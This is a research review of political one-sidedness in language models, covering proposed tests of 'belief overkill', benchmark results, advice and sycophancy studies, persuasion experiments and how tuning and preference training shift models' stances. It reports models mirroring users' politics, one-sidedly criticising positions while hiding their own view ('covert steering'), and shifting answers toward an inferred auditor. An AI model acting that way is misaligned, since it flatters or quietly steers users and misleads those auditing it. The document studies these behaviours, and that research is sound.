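If the evidence on cost counts mildly against the death penalty, at −0.2, and k = 0.3, a model assigned to support the penalty would rate the cost argument at 0.1, so it would no longer count cost as a drawback. A model assigned to oppose the penalty would rate the same argument at −0.5. To use this formula, the researchers would first have to convert the murder rate, the cost and the families' answers to a common scale on which positive numbers favor the penalty.

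### Controlling for repetition and role-play

The test so far gives the model only one question per conversation, so it has no earlier estimate to repeat. In ordinary use, a model makes several judgments in one answer, and they could agree because the model repeats its earlier estimates, even if its verdict has no effect. Researchers can separate the two effects by varying the verdict and the earlier estimates independently.

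| | No stance | Assigned stance |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier estimate visible | Baseline | Influence of the verdict |
| Earlier estimate visible | Influence of repetition | Both together |

The researchers should show an estimate favorable to the penalty in a random half of the conversations and an unfavorable one in the other half. They would present the estimate as the model's own, since Gemma's tendency to keep an answer depended on the answer being attributed to it. They should also include some questions where a high number favors the penalty and others where a low number does. A supporter would expect a low murder rate but a high share of comforted families, so a model that just repeated high numbers would not look like a consistent supporter.

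Another control would assign the model a stance on an unrelated policy, such as school uniforms. If defending school uniforms made the model judge the death penalty's effects more favorably, approving language in general would explain the shift better than a verdict on the death penalty would.

Role-play is harder to rule out. A model assigned the view that execution is right may answer as it thinks a supporter would, even if the researchers ask for its best estimate. They could test for this by separately asking the model to predict a typical supporter's answers. If its own estimates moved all the way to those predictions, it would probably be role-playing.

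A safer method is to let the model reach its own verdict, as Simon and colleagues did with students by changing the location of a job. Researchers could describe a plan to start school an hour later and vary only the cost of the buses, so that the plan saves the district money in one version and costs it millions in the other. Most models would presumably support the first version and reject the second. The researchers would then ask how much longer pupils would sleep, which doesn't depend on the cost of the buses. Some conversations should include the cost but not ask for a decision, to separate the effect of reaching a verdict from the effect of reading about the cost.

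### Adapting Baron's candidates

Baron's design needs one change to work with a model. He relied on differences among his participants, some of whom loved a candidate's moral position while others hated it. A single model gives more or less the same moral opinions each time, so researchers would have to pair the same tax policy with a moral position the model supports in one prompt and with the opposite position in another.

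The result would be directly comparable with Baron's. If a model rated the two moral positions at opposite extremes, an effect as large as the one he found in people would change its rating of the tax policy by about 0.38 points on his scale.

Some pages would today describe candidates who follow a party line, and a model might rate a tax policy differently because it recognizes the party. Using issues that divide people within each party, such as nuclear power and the legal status of sex work, would reduce this problem. The researchers could also ask for the overall preference first, as Baron did, or last, or not at all. With a model, they can test each version in a new conversation.

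### Which results would count

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Estimates move toward the model's verdict with no earlier estimate visible | Belief overkill, if the controls below show no similar shift |
| Estimates move only when an earlier estimate is visible | Repetition |
| Estimates move as far after a stance on an unrelated policy | General tone of the conversation |
| Estimates move when the stance is assigned, but not when the model reaches its own verdict | Role-play or advocacy |
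| Verdicts differ but estimates stay the same | No belief overkill in this setting |

The strongest evidence would be a model that accepts a drawback when it has no stance but rejects it after reaching a favorable verdict for an unrelated reason. A shift on one question would be weak evidence, because that question might be connected to the reason for the verdict in a way the researchers missed. Similar shifts on several independent questions, for several policies and in both directions, would be much harder to explain otherwise.

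A negative result would show only that a model's estimates don't change with its verdict. The estimates could still all favor abolishing the death penalty, for example, even when nobody has mentioned a stance. The evidence might really favor that side on every question, or the model might have learned its estimates from writers who had already adjusted their beliefs about the separate arguments to fit their overall verdict. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to compare each estimate with the best available evidence on that question.

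## Do models show both sides when they write or give advice?

Essays and advice reveal more about one-sidedness than one-word survey answers do, because they show which arguments a model includes. When a model writes about a political issue without further instructions, it often favors one side but usually mentions something on the other. Advice varies more from model to model. Some models support whatever view the user already holds, others avoid taking a side, and at least one often argues for its own view. A model that leaves out a policy's drawback might still acknowledge it if asked, so omitting an argument is weaker evidence of belief overkill than denying it.

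### Essays, blogs and other texts

In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues built a test from requests that real people had sent to chatbots. They turned the requests into 3,916 templates, such as "write a blog about", and combined each template with 212 political issues. Every issue had a neutral version ("capitalism"), a positive one ("capitalism being good") and a negative one ("capitalism being bad"), for a total of 2.49 million prompts. For the journal version, published in April 2026, they ran 636,000 of these prompts on ten models from 2024 and 2025.

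One of the ten models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, also sorted every text by how it treated the issue. A text counted as mostly positive or mostly negative if it strongly favored one side but briefly mentioned the other. In checks against human labels, Llama almost never labeled support as opposition, but it sometimes confused these texts with wholly one-sided ones.

For four of the models, the table shows the number of issues on which at least half of the texts from neutral prompts fell into the same group.

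| Model | Only positive | Mostly positive | Neutral | Mostly negative | Only negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12 | 55 | 69 | 20 | 24 | 180 |
| Grok-3-mini | 4 | 55 | 78 | 15 | 22 | 174 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13 | 45 | 62 | 14 | 26 | 160 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 8 | 42 | 63 | 19 | 27 | 159 |

All ten models had a clear default stance on at least 70% of the issues, but that stance was often neutral. GPT-4o-mini was usually neutral on 69 of its 180 issues. On another 75, its usual text favored one side but mentioned the other. Its usual text was wholly one-sided on only 36. The totals may miss some leanings, because if 45% of the texts on an issue are wholly positive and another 45% are mostly positive, neither group reaches half.

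Some of the one-sidedness is appropriate. GPT-4o-mini's most consistently negative texts were about domestic violence, the Holocaust, racial discrimination, sexual coercion and racism, and few people would want a balanced essay on those. But it treated issues that divide Americans unevenly. It was nearly always neutral about the ethics of abortion and genetic engineering, but wholly positive about gender-inclusive language and reducing carbon emissions.

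The wording of the issues may explain part of this difference. "The ethics of abortion" names a debate, whereas "the reduction of carbon emissions" names a goal and leaves out how to reach it. A prompt about a carbon tax might well produce more texts that mention higher fuel prices.

The models resembled one another closely on most issues, so asking a second model would rarely give a reader a different slant. They disagreed most on Chinese politics, where the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek were more neutral or positive than the rest. Röttger and colleagues also compared the models' stances on 20 issues with American voters' answers on a polling website. On 17 of them, the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans. Democrats were almost evenly split on the ethics of the death penalty, but every model wrote against it much more often than for it.

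When asked for a positive or negative text, the models usually complied but often added something from the other side. GPT-4o-mini wrote consistently positive texts on 167 issues when asked to, but on 77 of those they usually mentioned a drawback too. Röttger and colleagues count this as a mild distortion, because the user didn't ask for the other side. The added drawbacks are also evidence against an extreme form of belief overkill, since they show that the model can acknowledge a drawback while arguing that something is good.

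### Separating the model's view from the user's

People who want advice often say which way they are leaning, and a model can respond to that as well as to the question. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, measured the two influences separately. They wrote or collected 220 questions with no accepted answer, each with two opposing positions. Fifty were about public policy, and the rest were about moral dilemmas, etiquette, software engineering and how far to trust AI. They put every question to six models in four framings, each time in a new conversation.

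| Framing | Example of the request |
|---|---|
| Forced choice | Is it acceptable to stand up as soon as a plane lands? Choose a side. |
| Advocacy | Give me the strongest argument that it is acceptable. |
| Hypothetical | Someone asked me whether it is acceptable. I lean toward yes. Help me think this through. |
| Advice | My plane has just landed and I'm deciding whether to stand up. I lean toward yes. Help me think this through. |

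The researchers repeated the forced choice six times to establish the model's own side. In the other three framings, they asked three times for each position to allow for random variation. Two LLM judges then scored how strongly each reply supported one side or the other, from −4 to 4. The researchers adjusted the signs so that a positive score meant the reply favored the side the model had chosen.

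Each question therefore has two scores. Let s₁ be the score when the user leans toward the model's side, and s₂ the score when the user leans away from it. Pradhan and colleagues combine them as follows:

Own influence: m = (s₁ + s₂)/2

Ask influence: d = (s₁ − s₂)/2

Own influence is how far the replies favor the model's side, whatever the user thinks. Ask influence is how far the replies change with the user's view.

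For example, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 chose the position that it is acceptable to ask a friend how much rent they pay. In one pair of replies, its reply to a user who agreed scored 1.5, and its reply to a user who disagreed scored 2.0. So m = (1.5 + 2.0)/2 = 1.75, and d = (1.5 − 2.0)/2 = −0.25. Both replies favored Sonnet's own view, and the user's opinion made little difference. A model that scored 3 with the first user and −3 with the second would have m = 0 and d = 3, because it would support each user's view equally strongly.

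The scores measure how strongly a reply supports a side overall, not how one-sided it is. The judges were told to count caveats only if they changed that overall support. A reply could therefore describe a policy's drawbacks honestly, recommend it, and still get a high score.

### Following the user, disagreeing or giving no verdict

All six models could argue for either position when asked. In the advocacy framing, d averaged 3.87 out of 4 and m was close to zero, so the arguments barely reflected the model's own choice. Developers' tests of political balance often use paired requests like these, and a model could do well on them without giving balanced advice.

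The models behaved very differently when a user asked for help thinking through a question. The table shows the averages for policy questions in the hypothetical framing. The two middle columns, calculated from m and d, give the average scores of replies to users who agreed with the model and to users who disagreed.

| Model | m | d | User agrees (m + d) | User disagrees (m − d) | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
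| Ministral 14B (Mistral) | 0.30 | 3.04 | 3.34 | −2.74 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (Alibaba) | 0.25 | 2.84 | 3.09 | −2.59 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | 0.19 | 2.75 | 2.94 | −2.56 | 5% |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 1.52 | 1.41 | 2.93 | 0.11 | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.98 | −0.36 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B (Meta) | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.68 | −0.60 | 88% |

Ministral, Qwen and GPT mostly supported the view the user already held, so two people with opposite views on a policy would typically each receive clear support for their own. Averaging the two replies would make these models look nearly balanced, although neither person would have received a balanced reply.

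Grok pushed its own view the most. When asked whether governments should cancel student debt on a large scale, it began all six replies with "No", whichever way the user leaned. Pradhan and colleagues describe Grok as overriding the user on policy, but that description fits its replies on student debt better than its replies on policy as a whole. Its replies to users who disagreed with it averaged 0.11, almost neutral. Because Grok nearly always reached a verdict, this average probably combines replies that rejected the user's view with others that supported it.

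Sonnet and Muse gave no verdict in about 88% of their policy replies. When they had to choose a side, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Sonnet on only 4%. Muse therefore seems to have left out strong positions that it takes when forced to choose, while Sonnet had few to leave out.

A reply that gives no verdict can still explain a policy's drawbacks poorly. On student debt and drug pricing, Sonnet typically offered to "pressure-test" the user's view and then gave the strongest case for it. How useful such a reply is depends on whether the objections that follow are serious.

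When users described a decision they had to make themselves, the models deferred to them less (d fell by about half a point on average) but stayed about as opinionated (m barely changed). The models also pushed their own views more than four times as hard on moral questions as on policy. Pradhan and colleagues attribute the differences between models to training, because all six could argue either side. They didn't compare versions of one model with different training, so they can't say which part of the training is responsible.

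### Criticism that depends on the model's view

A second pair of LLM judges looked for replies that criticized one position without giving its merits. In the hypothetical framing, across all five subjects, 46% of replies one-sidedly criticized the user's position when the model had chosen the opposite side, compared with 16% when it had chosen the same side. The gap was larger for one-sided praise of the position opposed to the user's, at 36% and 4%.

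This result is closer to belief overkill than a stance score is, because it concerns how models treat arguments. People similarly judge evidence more harshly when it contradicts their views. But a model with good reasons to reject a position should also find more to criticize in it. The one-sidedness of the criticism is stronger evidence of overkill, since both positions on a contested question normally have some merit. Still, more than half of the replies to users who disagreed with the model avoided one-sided criticism.

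The researchers used the side each model already took instead of assigning one at random. A model may have rejected a policy because of the criticisms it gives, and it shows belief overkill only if it gives them because it has already rejected the policy.

In 85% of the replies that one-sidedly criticized the user's position, the model never presented a view as its own. Pradhan and colleagues call this covert steering. The term is too strong for Grok, which stated its verdicts as facts. Its critical replies therefore almost never counted as disclosing a view, but a user who reads that governments should not cancel student debt can tell which position the reply supports. Without Grok, the figure is still about 80%. Sonnet disclosed a view in 42% of its critical replies, far more often than any other model.

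Pradhan and colleagues also examined the internal activity of the three models with public parameters (Ministral, Qwen and Muse). They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads this activity, to detect whether a model's own side matched the user's. On policy questions, the probe was right 88% of the time for Ministral, compared with a baseline of 53%. Ministral's internal activity therefore contained information about its own side that barely showed in its advice, which followed the user almost completely.

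They then altered the activity to reverse this signal. In the hypothetical framing, Qwen's average score went from 1.29 in favor of its own side to −1.76. Ministral's replies also reversed, although about half were garbled at full strength, and Muse's hardly changed. Random alterations of the same size didn't have this effect. In the advocacy framing, all three models kept arguing for the side assigned in the prompt.

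A test for belief overkill needs to change the model's verdict, and this method could do that. Researchers would also have to ask the model to estimate a policy's effects separately, and check that the alteration doesn't just make the model more agreeable. Pradhan and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may partly detect something broader than agreement with one position.

### One-sidedness that starts with the user

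Users can reveal their politics without saying what they think of a policy. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) call it ideological mimicry when a model shifts its stance toward the position suggested by cues about a user's politics. They tested ten models on contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia, using three kinds of cue.

The first was vocabulary, such as using "undocumented migrants" in one version of a question and "illegal immigrants" in another. Changing the term reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for seven models with publicly available parameters, and in 4.2% for three closed models. Reversals were less common when the models answered in their own words (9.8% and 1.2%) than when they chose from a list (24.0% and 7.3%). The 9.8% figure is uncertain because it ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on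 which LLM judge scored the answers.

The second cue was an assumption in the question, for example that immigration strains public services or that it helps the economy. Opposing assumptions moved the average stance by 1.14 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.74 for vocabulary. Some of that movement may be reasonable, because a question that mentions public services also gives the model an argument to consider.

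The third cue was a short biography of the user. The policy question stayed the same, and a user's politics are not evidence of whether a policy works. Yet the gap between answers to liberal and conservative users ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. The user's race, gender, age and education had little effect. This is good evidence that a model's stance can shift toward the user's politics for reasons unrelated to the policy's merits.

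Giving a model opposite cues can help show whether one-sidedness comes from the cue or the model. If its replies favor opposite sides, the cue is responsible, and if they favor the same side, the model probably is. Many replies will reflect both. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that cues on one side of an issue moved answers by 0.74 points from the models' usual stance, while cues on the other side moved them by only 0.23. The researchers suggest that models may respond more to cues that agree with their leaning, but they didn't test this.

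A shift in stance doesn't show whether a model has stopped acknowledging trade-offs. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) measured this more directly in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to adopt or flatter the position its user has expressed. The researchers gave 13 models short invented news items with evidence for both sides of a policy dispute. One item reported that stricter air quality rules had increased investment in renewable energy by 22% and raised manufacturers' compliance costs by 12%.

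The models had to comment on each item in at most 200 words. Some prompts also included the user's political group, opinion, or both. Three LLM judges then checked whether each comment ignored trade-offs and treated one position as the only defensible one, and whether it left out one side's facts.

| Information about the user | Ignores trade-offs | Omits one side's facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 9% |
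| Political group | 30% | 20% |
| Opinion | 38% | 28% |
| Both | 49% | 39% |

A stated opinion doubled the share of comments that ignored trade-offs and tripled the share that omitted one side's facts. Every news item contained evidence for both sides, so the omissions weren't due to missing information. The word limit was the same throughout, so it can't explain the increase. The 18% in the first row roughly measures one-sidedness that doesn't depend on knowing the user, though the request for a short opinion may have contributed to it.

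The added one-sidedness was not always flattery, since Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 tended to move away from the user's stated opinion. A comment that argues against the user can also ignore trade-offs. Kimi was one of the models most influenced by the user's political group, and its comments moved to the right when a user from a conservative group expressed a left-leaning opinion. Across the 13 models, those that responded most to a political group tended to respond least to an opinion (rank correlation −0.76). A test that uses only stated opinions would therefore miss some models that adapt to their users' politics.

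### Do one-sided replies change people's minds?

It is less clear whether a model's ordinary replies influence political opinions than whether a model can persuade on request. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested both in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, the revised version of their comparison between models and voters. They asked 1,523 Americans about proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each topic, they randomly assigned whether a participant first had a three-minute conversation with a model and what instructions the model had.

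Conversations with models told to argue for one side moved participants' answers 10.6 percentage points further toward that side than conversations with unsteered models, which were told only to stay on topic. The unsteered models had no detectable effect (−0.2 points), and the result rules out an effect as large as the minimum the researchers had set in advance as meaningful. A model told to present both sides didn't detectably change opinions either.

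The null result may be less reassuring than it looks. Aldahoul and colleagues chose the unsteered models for their positions on a survey and checked whether participants moved toward those positions. But only 50% of the unsteered conversations ended on the side the survey predicted, compared with 60% of the steered ones. A model that gives a conservative answer on a questionnaire may not argue for it in conversation. We therefore can't tell from this experiment what happens when an unsteered model does give a one-sided reply. The experiment also recorded only whether participants supported or opposed a policy, so they could have become less aware of its drawbacks without changing their answer.

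*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) found that models can change people's opinions without being told to argue for a side. The study compared conversations with models to deliberative polls, in which randomly chosen citizens read balanced material, discuss it in small groups and question experts who disagree. In the experiment, 4,088 Americans talked with one of six models, either about policy proposals or about travel. The conversations lasted about ten minutes on average. The 65 proposals came from earlier polls and covered subjects such as taxes, energy, voting and chatbots.

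After conversations with models, average opinions tended to move in the same direction as in the deliberative polls. There was no such relationship in the group that talked about travel. This doesn't contradict the experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, which tested for movement toward a model's supposed side. People can change their minds because they learn something about a proposal, even if the model doesn't favor either answer.

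The polls also narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The conversations with models didn't (the change was +0.03, which could easily be chance). Individual opinions became slightly more spread out after the conversations, but the difference from the travel group wasn't statistically significant. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may explain the lack of convergence, though they didn't test this. Participants in a deliberative poll meet people who disagree with them, whereas a model that follows the user's lean can leave out the strongest objections.

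A reply that admits trade-offs may also be less persuasive. In the second experiment of *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, chatbots argued against participants' views on the minimum wage and on college tuition for illegal immigrants. An LLM rated 4,790 of the conversations from 1 to 5 for their use of each of ten strategies. Each additional rating point for hedging and trade-offs was associated with 0.117 points less movement toward the chatbot's position on a five-point scale. The same increase was associated with 0.334 points less movement for rebutting the participant, and 0.379 points more for urging them to take action, such as signing a petition.

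This seems to count against Baron's suggestion that many people find a speaker who acknowledges the other side more convincing, but the study didn't assign the strategies at random. A chatbot may concede more when a participant is already resisting its arguments, which would produce the same correlation even if the concessions helped. The rating also combines admitting a policy's drawbacks with expressing uncertainty, and people could respond well to one and badly to the other. To isolate the effect of admitting drawbacks, researchers could have a chatbot state a policy's main drawback in a random half of conversations and omit it in the rest, while expressing the same confidence in both.

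## Does training on human feedback strengthen the effect?

Tuned models give more politically consistent answers than their base models, at least in the three model families that researchers have compared directly. It is much less clear that human feedback causes the change. Supervised tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, seems to shape the model's positions more than human feedback does. Training on human feedback may still make the model more likely to take a side.

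### How feedback could make answers one-sided

Suppose raters compare two answers that recommend a carbon tax. One lists only benefits, and the other also says that fuel prices will rise. We don't know which answer raters would prefer, but some may prefer the one-sided answer because it is tidier and sounds more confident. Training can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model.

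The reward model gives each answer a score r. It predicts that people will prefer answer A to answer B with probability e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)). If 60% of raters prefer the one-sided answer, its score should be higher than the other answer's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

During RLHF, developers usually reward the model for high scores but penalize it for moving away from its starting version. If the penalty has weight β, ideal training multiplies the original probability of an answer with score r by e^(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the model originally gave the two answers equally often, the odds of the one-sided answer become (0.6/0.4)^(1/β) to 1.

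| Penalty weight β | One-sided answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 98% |

Real training may stop well short of this ideal. Still, with a weak penalty, a model can learn to almost always give the kind of answer that only a small majority of raters prefer. The same effect can also make answers less one-sided. If developers tell raters to reward answers that admit a policy's drawbacks, and 60% of the raters' choices favor such answers, the model could end up admitting the drawbacks 98% of the time.

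Tuning also narrows the range of answers a model gives. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) measured this in OLMo 3 7B, whose developers publish its intermediate versions. They gave each version 4,442 requests for an arbitrary choice, such as a random popular butterfly. They repeated each request 30 times and counted how many requests got the same answer more than 65% of the time. This happened on 17.8% of requests for the base model, 35.8% after supervised tuning, 46.2% after training on preferences, and 51.5% after a final stage that rewarded answers a program could check. Kinds of training other than human feedback therefore also narrow a model's answers.

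Tuning could make a model look more partisan by narrowing its range of answers, without changing which answers it favors. Suppose a base model gives the liberal answer 60% of the time on every survey question. If tuning makes it always give its more likely answer, all its answers become liberal. But if the base model leans liberal on half the questions and conservative on the other half, the same tuning makes its answer to each question more consistent and leaves the answers evenly split overall.

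### Three base models and their tuned versions

Aldahoul and colleagues made the most direct comparison by giving their voter survey to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They asked each question ten times, five with "Support" listed before "Oppose" and five with the order reversed, and kept the most common answer. The table shows the results for the 2022 questions, with the counts of conservative and liberal answers calculated from the percentages and variances they published.

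| Model | Base: conservative / liberal | Base: variance | Tuned: conservative / liberal | Tuned: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 3 | 17 / 24 | 0.97 | 9 / 33 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12 / 34 | 0.77 | 8 / 38 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 21 / 24 | 1.00 | 9 / 37 | 0.63 |

A low variance on this measure means that most answers fall on one side. The median voter scored 0.79 and strong partisans averaged 0.61, so tuning took all three models to roughly the level of strong partisans. It also moved them to the left, to around −2.75 on a scale where the average strong Democrat scored −3.06. Qwen moved 3.4 points, Falcon 2.9 and Llama 1.0. The shifts on the 2024 questions were similar, at 3.0, 2.4 and 1.6 points.

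As in the comparison with voters, the move to the left and the rise in consistency are the same finding. Narrowing can't explain the change, because the researchers had already used only each base model's most common answer to each question. Tuning must have changed that answer on some questions.

Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that tuning rather than pretraining produces the partisan pattern. That fits Qwen and Falcon, whose base versions split their answers fairly evenly, but it fits poorly with Llama, whose base version already gave the liberal answer to 34 of 46 questions. Tuning added only four.

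The comparison covers only three model families, and the researchers call the consistency analysis exploratory because they had not planned it. The comparison also treats tuning as one step, so the results can't show how much of the change comes from human feedback.

### Is a base model balanced or just noisy?

A model that answered at random would also look balanced. If it flipped a coin for each of 46 questions, its expected variance would be 1 − 1/46, or about 0.98, which is close to the figures for base Falcon and base Qwen. A fourth base model, Mistral Nemo, chose whichever option came first, and Aldahoul and colleagues excluded it.

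We can calculate how many arbitrary answers it would take to hide a base model's lean. Suppose base Qwen leaned as far left as tuned Qwen, which gave 80% liberal answers, but answered some questions arbitrarily and split those evenly. It would have to answer about 89% of the questions arbitrarily to bring its share of liberal answers down to the 53% it gave. The figure is about 70% for Falcon and 27% for Llama.

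If the models made these arbitrary choices afresh each time, Qwen's answers would match across the two orderings only about 56% of the time and Falcon's about 65%. The researchers found that answers matched more than 85% of the time for every base model they kept. So unstable guessing can't explain the even split in Qwen and Falcon, though it could explain Llama's smaller change.

A model's answers can stay the same when the options are reversed and still be arbitrary. A model that chose "Support" for every proposal would pass this test, and it would look politically mixed because the survey contains both liberal and conservative proposals. To detect this, researchers need to reverse the proposals themselves.

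In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) tested models on 239 policy statements from European voting-advice questionnaires. They presented each statement in its original form, in three paraphrases, with a negation and with its meaning inverted. They combined these versions with 12 sets of instructions and collected 2,160 answers per statement from each model.

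The base version of OLMo 3 7B leaned the same way as its tuned versions, but more weakly. It favored a larger welfare state and more environmental protection, for example, but had no statistically significant stance on two of the eight policy areas. Ceron and colleagues attribute the weak signal to base models' difficulty in following instructions. Tuning seems to have either strengthened this model's existing lean or made it easier to detect.

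*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) reports that base models' free-text policy recommendations also contain mostly left-leaning views, though the skew is generally milder than in chat models. An even split on a forced-choice survey is therefore weak evidence that a base model has balanced views.

Tuned models pose a different measurement problem because they may adapt their answers to whoever they infer is asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six tuned models leaned left by default but moved right when the prompt described the asker as a conservative Republican. The shift to the right was eight times as large as the opposite shift, and models that started further left moved more. The paper interprets the default lean as partly an attempt to please an imagined liberal questioner. A simpler possible explanation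 is that a model already far to the left has little room to move further left. But if the paper is right, some of the gap between base and tuned models comes from a learned tendency to please the user.

### What reward models favor

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues reported in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* that RLHF made models express stronger views on gun rights and immigration. A model's views can become stronger without becoming more consistent. For example, it could become firmly conservative on guns and firmly liberal on immigration.

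Fulay, Brannon and colleagues later looked for the source of such views in the reward model. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), they used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements. The two statements in each pair were on the same topic and similar in style and length. Three publicly available reward models, trained on ordinary human preferences, all gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

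The researchers then tested whether rewarding only truth would avoid this. They trained reward models of three sizes on four sets of true and false statements, including science questions and everyday facts, after removing the few political examples they found. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward model still scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones.

Differences in style, such as more negative words in false statements, seemed to explain the lean for only one of the four sets. Some left-leaning statements, for example on climate change, may be more accurate, in which case a reward for truth should favor them. The lean may also come from the base models that the researchers turned into reward models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) argues that biases carry over in this way, which would make it harder to blame the human raters.

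The direction of a reward model's lean varies by issue. Both the ordinary reward models and those trained on truth favored conservative statements about taxes, and those trained on truth also favored conservative statements about the death penalty. A chat model trained with such rewards could move left on climate and right on taxes, which would make it less consistent across issues.

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gives another reason to doubt that reward models uniformly lean left. She compared seven reward models' scores for survey answers with the opinions of 60 demographic groups. The models best matched Americans from the South with less formal education, and they matched people with more extreme political ideologies relatively poorly. Two of the seven, UltraRM and an OpenAssistant model, came from the same projects as reward models that Fulay and colleagues had found to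 lean left.

The two methods measure different things. Fulay and colleagues tested which of two partisan statements scores higher, while Elle converted the scores for all possible answers into a spread of opinion and compared it with the spread within each group. On Elle's measure, a reward model that scored every answer about equally would match whichever group was most divided, even if it shared none of that group's views.

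Neither study tested whether reward models give one-sided arguments higher scores, which is the question that matters most for belief overkill. Researchers would need to compare two answers that support the same policy and are equal in length and quality, but only one of which mentions the policy's main drawback. If the reward model regularly gave a higher score to the answer that omits the drawback, RLHF would directly reinforce one-sided argument.

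### Exaggerated Democrats and Republicans

Feedback might also strengthen a model's stereotypes about other people's politics. In *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025) asked models where the two American parties stand on ten issues, then compared the answers with the positions of people who identified with each party. In a small test, they also compared the base version of Llama 2 70B with its chat version, which was trained with RLHF.

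The table averages their published results over the ten issues. Nine issues used a seven-point scale, and abortion used a four-point scale. Higher numbers are more conservative.

| Source of the position | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party supporters' own positions | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| People's guesses about the parties | 4.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Llama 2 base | 3.9 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
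| Llama 2 chat | 4.8 | 2.7 | 2.1 |

On average, the chat version exaggerated the gap between the parties more than the base version did, and Jeoung and colleagues suggest that the raters' mental shortcuts may have entered the training data. But the chat version also placed both parties further to the right, which brought its picture of Democrats closer to their real positions. On health insurance, it showed a gap of four points between the parties, compared with six in the base version.

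Some of the base model's apparent moderation came from errors. It placed Republicans to the left of Democrats on how to respond to urban unrest, and placed both parties at the far left on government aid to Black Americans. Correcting such errors would widen the gap even if training added no stereotype. The survey data also cover several decades, so a model that describes today's parties accurately could seem to exaggerate.

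### Following a model through its training

Comparing a base model with a finished chat model can't separate the effects of supervised tuning from those of preference training. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) came closer to separating them by training their own models and testing them during training. They used 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and had GPT-4o classify each reply as supportive, neutral or opposed.

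Supervised tuning changed the models quickly, and its effect depended on the examples, so it didn't always make them more partisan. Tuning a small Llama 3 model on WildChat, a set of real conversations with earlier versions of ChatGPT, raised the probability of a neutral reply about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. Bhatia and colleagues think this happened because the older ChatGPT often gave neutral replies or refused to take a side. Tuning the same base model on Alpaca, a set of computer-generated instructions and answers, raised the probability of a neutral reply by only 1 point and of a supportive one by 15.

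They then trained models on UltraFeedback, a large collection of preferences, using three methods. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the classic form of RLHF, uses a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) and a simpler variant, SimPO, learn from the preferences without one. The table shows how much the probability of a neutral reply changed, in percentage points.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
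|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −5 | −13 | −10 |
| Immigration | −10 | −12 | −17 |
| Climate change | −18 | −10 | −24 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe these changes as minimal and conclude that preference training rarely realigns the values set by supervised tuning. They think the preferred and rejected answers in such datasets are too alike politically to teach a new position. That conclusion is reasonable for which side a model takes, but the steady fall in neutral replies matters more for one-sidedness, and at 24 points it is not small.

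With PPO and SimPO, nearly all the replies that stopped being neutral became supportive. With DPO, most of those about immigration and climate change became opposed, although the preferences were the same. The training method can therefore affect which side a model takes.

This is the best available evidence that preference training makes models more likely to take sides, but it has two gaps. GPT-4, not people, produced the ratings in UltraFeedback, so the experiment tests the training method more than the effect of human judgment. GPT-4o also classified only each reply's position, not whether the reply mentioned the policy's drawbacks.

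The tuning data helps explain why supervised tuning has so much influence. Ceron and colleagues classified samples of the documents used to train OLMo 3. Political documents made up only 2% to 3% of the tuning data, but left-leaning ones outnumbered right-leaning ones by 6.3 to 1 in the supervised examples and 4.5 to 1 in the preference data, compared with 1.8 to 1 in the main pretraining data.

Across the eight policy areas, the stances in each dataset correlated closely with those of the model trained on it (0.91 to 0.96). The correlation was already high for the base model and barely rose with tuning, so it doesn't show that the lopsided examples caused the later models to lean further.

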